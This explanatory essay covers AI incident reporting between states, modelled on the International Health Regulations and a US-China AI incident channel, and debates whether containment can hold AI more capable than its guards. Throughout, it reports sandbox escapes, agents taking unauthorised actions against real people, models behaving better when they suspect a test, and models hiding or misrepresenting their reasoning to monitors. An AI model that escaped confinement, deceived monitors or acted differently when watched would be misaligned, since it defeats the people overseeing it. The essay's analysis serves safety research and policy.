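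The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, set a more practical trigger for reporting. Officials assess whether an outbreak's effects are serious, whether it is unusual, whether it may spread internationally, and whether it may lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A few diseases, including SARS, always require a report. WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them.

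WHO used this power at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Its office in China found a statement on a Wuhan health commission's website on December 31, 2019, and WHO asked for information the next day. China replied on January 3, although the rules call for an initial reply within 24 hours. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and dozens of countries responded by restricting travel from southern Africa. Other governments may well have concluded that prompt reporting harms the country that does it.

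The health regulations are probably the best model for AI, because officials can apply them by answering simple questions before they understand the cause. For AI, the questions might be whether an agent has entered outside systems, is still running, and could reach another country. The power to follow up unofficial reports would have been useful in July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew of its own part in it. But a country that reported an escaped model might face sanctions or a ban on its companies' products, as South Africa faced travel restrictions.

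### What the United States and China have agreed

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US and China agreed to hold new talks on AI safety. Former US officials expected the talks to give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). The first session took place during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Before the next summit, economic officials also discussed giving each other early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

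That summit, in Washington, produced an agreement to set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The phrase comes from *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), a list from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs that includes three sentences on AI. The White House statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but calls AI "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term. Neither statement defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

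Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the two sides also expected to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xi and President Joe Biden had made a narrower commitment in 2024, to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control.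 The scope of the new commitment is unclear because Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". It concerns how armed forces choose to use AI, so it would not help with an agent that had escaped from a company.

By the end of November, neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel was working. If the July attack had reached China under these arrangements, US officials would have had to decide for themselves whether it counted as an incident. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could usefully name an office on each side to answer calls at all hours, and list a few events that require a call, such as an agent breaking into computers in the other country or a government preparing to cut off its networks. They should also make sure that someone will answer, because China's defense minister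 declined a call from the US defense secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Operators of the Moscow–Washington link tested it every hour for decades.

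## Can security methods hold a system more capable than its guards?

Emergency plans and warning channels exist because containment can fail. Some researchers think it is bound to fail once an AI is much more capable than the people and machines guarding it. Events in 2026 provided new evidence both for and against this view.

### Three positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for more than twenty years that an AI much more capable than its guards would get out through any channel that makes it useful. People use an AI by acting on its answers, so the answers affect the world. If people could work out all the consequences of an answer, they would hardly need the AI. Guards can also block only the routes they have thought of, and a better planner will think of others, just as a chess beginner can be confident of losing to a grandmaster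 without knowing how it will happen.

Starting in 2002, Yudkowsky played a confined AI in text conversations with five volunteers who were sure they would never release it. He says three of them released it. This is weak evidence, because the transcripts are secret and little was at stake, but an AI more capable than its guards might be more persuasive than a human.

Many security engineers accept that confinement may not last, and defend it as a way to gain time and evidence. Anthropic could look for past break-ins because it had kept records of its tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest hacking tests in August after agents took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment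 for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most of its testing about two months later, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

Critics sometimes overstate what developers claim for containment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges that, when staff use the company's models internally, its safeguards are "likely" to prevent a catastrophe caused by known kinds of misbehaviour. It rates them only "somewhat likely" to prevent one caused by a model with severe, undetected faults that affect all its behaviour. The company considers such a model very unlikely to exist, but this case worries Yudkowsky most.

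A third group objects to treating AI as a weapon. If companies keep their best models behind guards and clearances, a few executives and officials control them, and containment offers no protection against those people. Outside researchers can't study the models or check what the companies say about them. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters in September that "we can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models" (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). Chan said that developers run models internally without important safeguards, so their published tests may not reflect how they use the models.

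This objection is stronger against secret evidence than against guarded weights. A company can guard a model's weights and still publish the model's failures, as Anthropic did. It can also sell a restricted version widely, as Anthropic does with Fable. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how organisations can apply for Mythos, the less restricted version. This access reduces the concentration of power, but Anthropic still chooses who gets Mythos.

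### A proof from computability theory

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that perfect containment is mathematically impossible. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a version in 2021. The researchers call a machine containable if a control program can stop it whenever it would harm people and let it act otherwise. They imagine a best case in which somebody has written flawless rules for preventing harm in a precise programming language, and ask whether a guard could apply them.

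Their proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can solve this for every possible program and input. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose somebody has written a program, Harm, that can examine any program and its input and always determine correctly whether running them would harm people.
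2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can't affect anyone, and then does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if T stops. It is therefore harmful if T stops and harmless if T runs forever.
4. Use Harm to examine HaltHarm. The result reveals whether T stops.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can do so, and therefore Harm can't exist.

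Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program. If so, no control program could always decide correctly whether to let the machine act.

The proof is sound, but it applies to a guard that never blocks a harmless program and never lets a harmful one through. A real guard can block every program it cannot show to be harmless. It would then stop all harmful programs, but also some harmless ones, including many versions of HaltHarm. It could still approve many other harmless programs because, as *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out, Turing's result does not stop a program from answering the halting question for some inputs.

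Real machines are also finite, whereas Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory. A program on a closed computer must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. A guard could in principle find out which by checking every state, but this is impractical because even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. A time limit is more useful, because a guard that stops every program after an hour doesn't need to know which ones would have run forever.

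The proof does not depend on the machine being intelligent, so it applies equally to phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees, confident that the programs are safe for practical purposes. They doubt that this confidence should extend to a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it rests on what a very capable system might do, not on the theorem.

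They also argue that formal verification can't help because it works only for restricted kinds of program. But engineers can verify the barrier instead of the AI behind it, much as the developers of seL4 verified their kernel.

Refusing everything doubtful makes an AI less useful, and how much less depends on what the guard is checking. Refusing every network connection that isn't on a list loses fairly little. Rejecting every drug design or long program that nobody fully understands loses much more, because those may be the answers people wanted the AI for. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest for answers that people have to judge before acting on them, and weaker for barriers that work without anyone understanding what the AI is doing, such as a missing network cable.

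### Break-ins and flaws

AI became much better at attacking computers in 2026. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a version of Mythos Preview completed an attack on one simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts and on another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the strongest hacking abilities of any model the company had released. In the same document, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents disclosed over the summer.

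Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said at a hearing on June 11 that Mythos had needed only hours to get into nearly all of the government's classified systems, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command.

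An unnamed US official later gave Finley a milder account. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the test together, and that the model had identified certain flaws within hours but couldn't necessarily exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, so outsiders can't tell how many systems the model examined or how much access it had at the start. The starting access matters because studying a system's code with its owner's help is much easier than breaking in from outside.

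Even the milder account should worry anyone who relies on ordinary software to confine a model. Classified systems are supposed to be among the best protected, so if they have flaws, a sandbox built from commercial products probably does too. OpenAI's agents had found such flaws in July. Gioino reports that in late September, a month after describing its reforms, the company disclosed another escape and paused training again.

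Defenders had some successes. In one AISI test that was impossible to solve because of a mistake, a model tried to reach the institute's testing infrastructure and set off a security alert. The model caused no damage and leaked nothing.

### Would the model leave if it could?

Containment is easier if a model doesn't take the openings it finds, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of AISI's 43 test runs. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, so the incident is evidence about the model's behaviour and not about its ability to break out.

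Its successor, Mythos 5.2, appears to behave better. Anthropic reported fewer sandbox escapes in controlled tests when it released the model in November, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026). Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported that in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

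This is a large improvement, but because the sandbox was weak on purpose, the test shows how often the model exploited a weakness, not whether a good sandbox would have contained it. A rate of 3.1% is also high for a company that runs many agents. If 50 agents each had such an opportunity and acted independently, the chance that at least one would take it is about 79%.

A bigger difficulty is that the model may behave better because it suspects a test. In the UK institute's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Anthropic's figure is lower because it counts only transcripts in which suspicion of a test shaped a real choice. cheema's LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) reports that this happened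 in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's audits of the model. The figures for three other recent Claude models were 32% to 36%.

How much of Mythos 5.2's improvement could come from suspecting tests depends on which figure is relevant. As a rough calculation, suppose it is no better than Mythos 5, except that it never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, testers would see misbehaviour in 0.04 × 39%, or about 1.6%, of scenarios, so suspicion alone could explain the whole improvement. If it suspects a test 43% of the time, they would see misbehaviour in 0.57 × 39%, or about 22%, so more than half of the improvement would have to come from something else.

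Neither figure comes from the sandbox test itself, and a model that considers that it might be in a test may still behave as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure probably exaggerates the problem. But cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how suspicion changes the model's behaviour, which a security engineer would need. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment is still low, but observes that such ratings come down to "vibes".

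Monitoring is supposed to catch what testing misses, but it is also getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent were weakening, some faster than the UK institute had expected.

### Fears inside the companies

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, drew on more than two dozen sources. They said that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the monitors. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", which is close to what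 Yudkowsky has long argued.

The sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't test the models. "Contain or control" also covers problems ranging from breaking out of a sandbox to ignoring an instruction. But employees know these models better than anyone else, and most have financial reasons to play down the danger. The UK institute's findings on monitoring, published eight days later, give part of their account some independent support.

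Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. That would keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, but it would also give a few companies sole use of the most powerful AI, which is what critics of the weapons approach fear. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The July attack supports this, since OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the damage.

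### Do defenders gain as much from AI?

An AI that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner, who, unlike the attacker, can repair it. Anthropic lets every user of Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code but blocks many riskier requests.

Defenders who have access to the best commercial models also get a head start. AISI found that two leading open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A software company therefore has perhaps half a year to find and fix flaws in its products before anyone can get comparable tools.

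In June, more than 100 security specialists used this kind of argument in a letter opposing the export order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use. According to the Associated Press, they told the government that the models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that it was dangerous to take good tools from defenders without a good reason. The first point weakens the second. If other models are nearly as good, the order did little to stop attackers, but it also harmed defenders less, because they could switch to those models. The letter makes a stronger case that the order was pointless than that it was dangerous.

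A developer guarding an unreleased model has no head start. The model in the sandbox may be better at finding flaws than any tool the guards trust. The guards could ask the model to inspect the sandbox, but they would not know whether it had left something out.

Finding most of the flaws may not be enough either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sandbox has 100 flaws, its owner has a 90% chance of finding and repairing each one, and the model inside has a 50% chance of finding each one that remains. If these chances are independent, the model has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one usable flaw. If the owner's rate rises to 99%, the model's chance falls to about 39%. If the sandbox is also simple enough to start with only 10 flaws, it falls to about 5%. Better testing helps a lot, but it works best on a small barrier, which Anderson's panel recommended in 1972.

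Machine-checked proof could help more than testing because it can rule out a whole class of flaws at once, and attackers gain nothing equivalent. The effort it takes seems to be falling quickly. Anthropic says its newest models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer could check every step. Mathematicians had expected this to take years. Software is harder in one respect, because people don't agree on what a secure sandbox must prevent, whereas they do agree on what Fermat's theorem states.

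AI probably helps defenders more than attackers when the defenders can build something small and new, such as the barrier around one laboratory's models. It probably helps attackers more against the old software that utilities and hospitals run, because finding a flaw takes hours and repairing it everywhere may take years. Neither proofs nor testing will help people judge whether a persuasive answer is safe to act on.

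### What would change people's minds

Researchers could test scepticism about containment by confining a strong model behind barriers that much weaker models design and monitor, then repeating the test with stronger and stronger confined models. If good barriers kept holding as the gap in capability grew, that would count against Yudkowsky's view. He might reply that a sufficiently clever AI would wait for a better opportunity, or that no current model is clever enough for the test to matter. Both replies have some force, but if no result could count against his view, it gives developers little help in deciding how to confine the models they have now.

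Engineers who favour containment should be most troubled by an escape from a small, verified barrier that staff had run properly, or by a model that talked carefully screened staff into relaxing its restrictions. The July incident was neither, since the barrier was ordinary software and people let the tests continue after several warnings. The escape that OpenAI disclosed in September may be more informative. If OpenAI's new, independent layers of isolation were all in place and working as designed, the sceptics' case is considerably stronger than it was in July.

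The argument for buying time also depends on somebody using that time to improve how AI risks are managed. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned in October that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks. If those practices keep falling further behind while the barriers hold, containment only postpones the problem.

Critics of the weapons approach should reconsider if criminals used a freely published model to cause a disaster that access controls would probably have prevented. Supporters of tight control should reconsider if published models reached the same abilities as restricted models a few months later and little harm followed, or if outside researchers given access quickly found a serious fault that a company's staff had missed.
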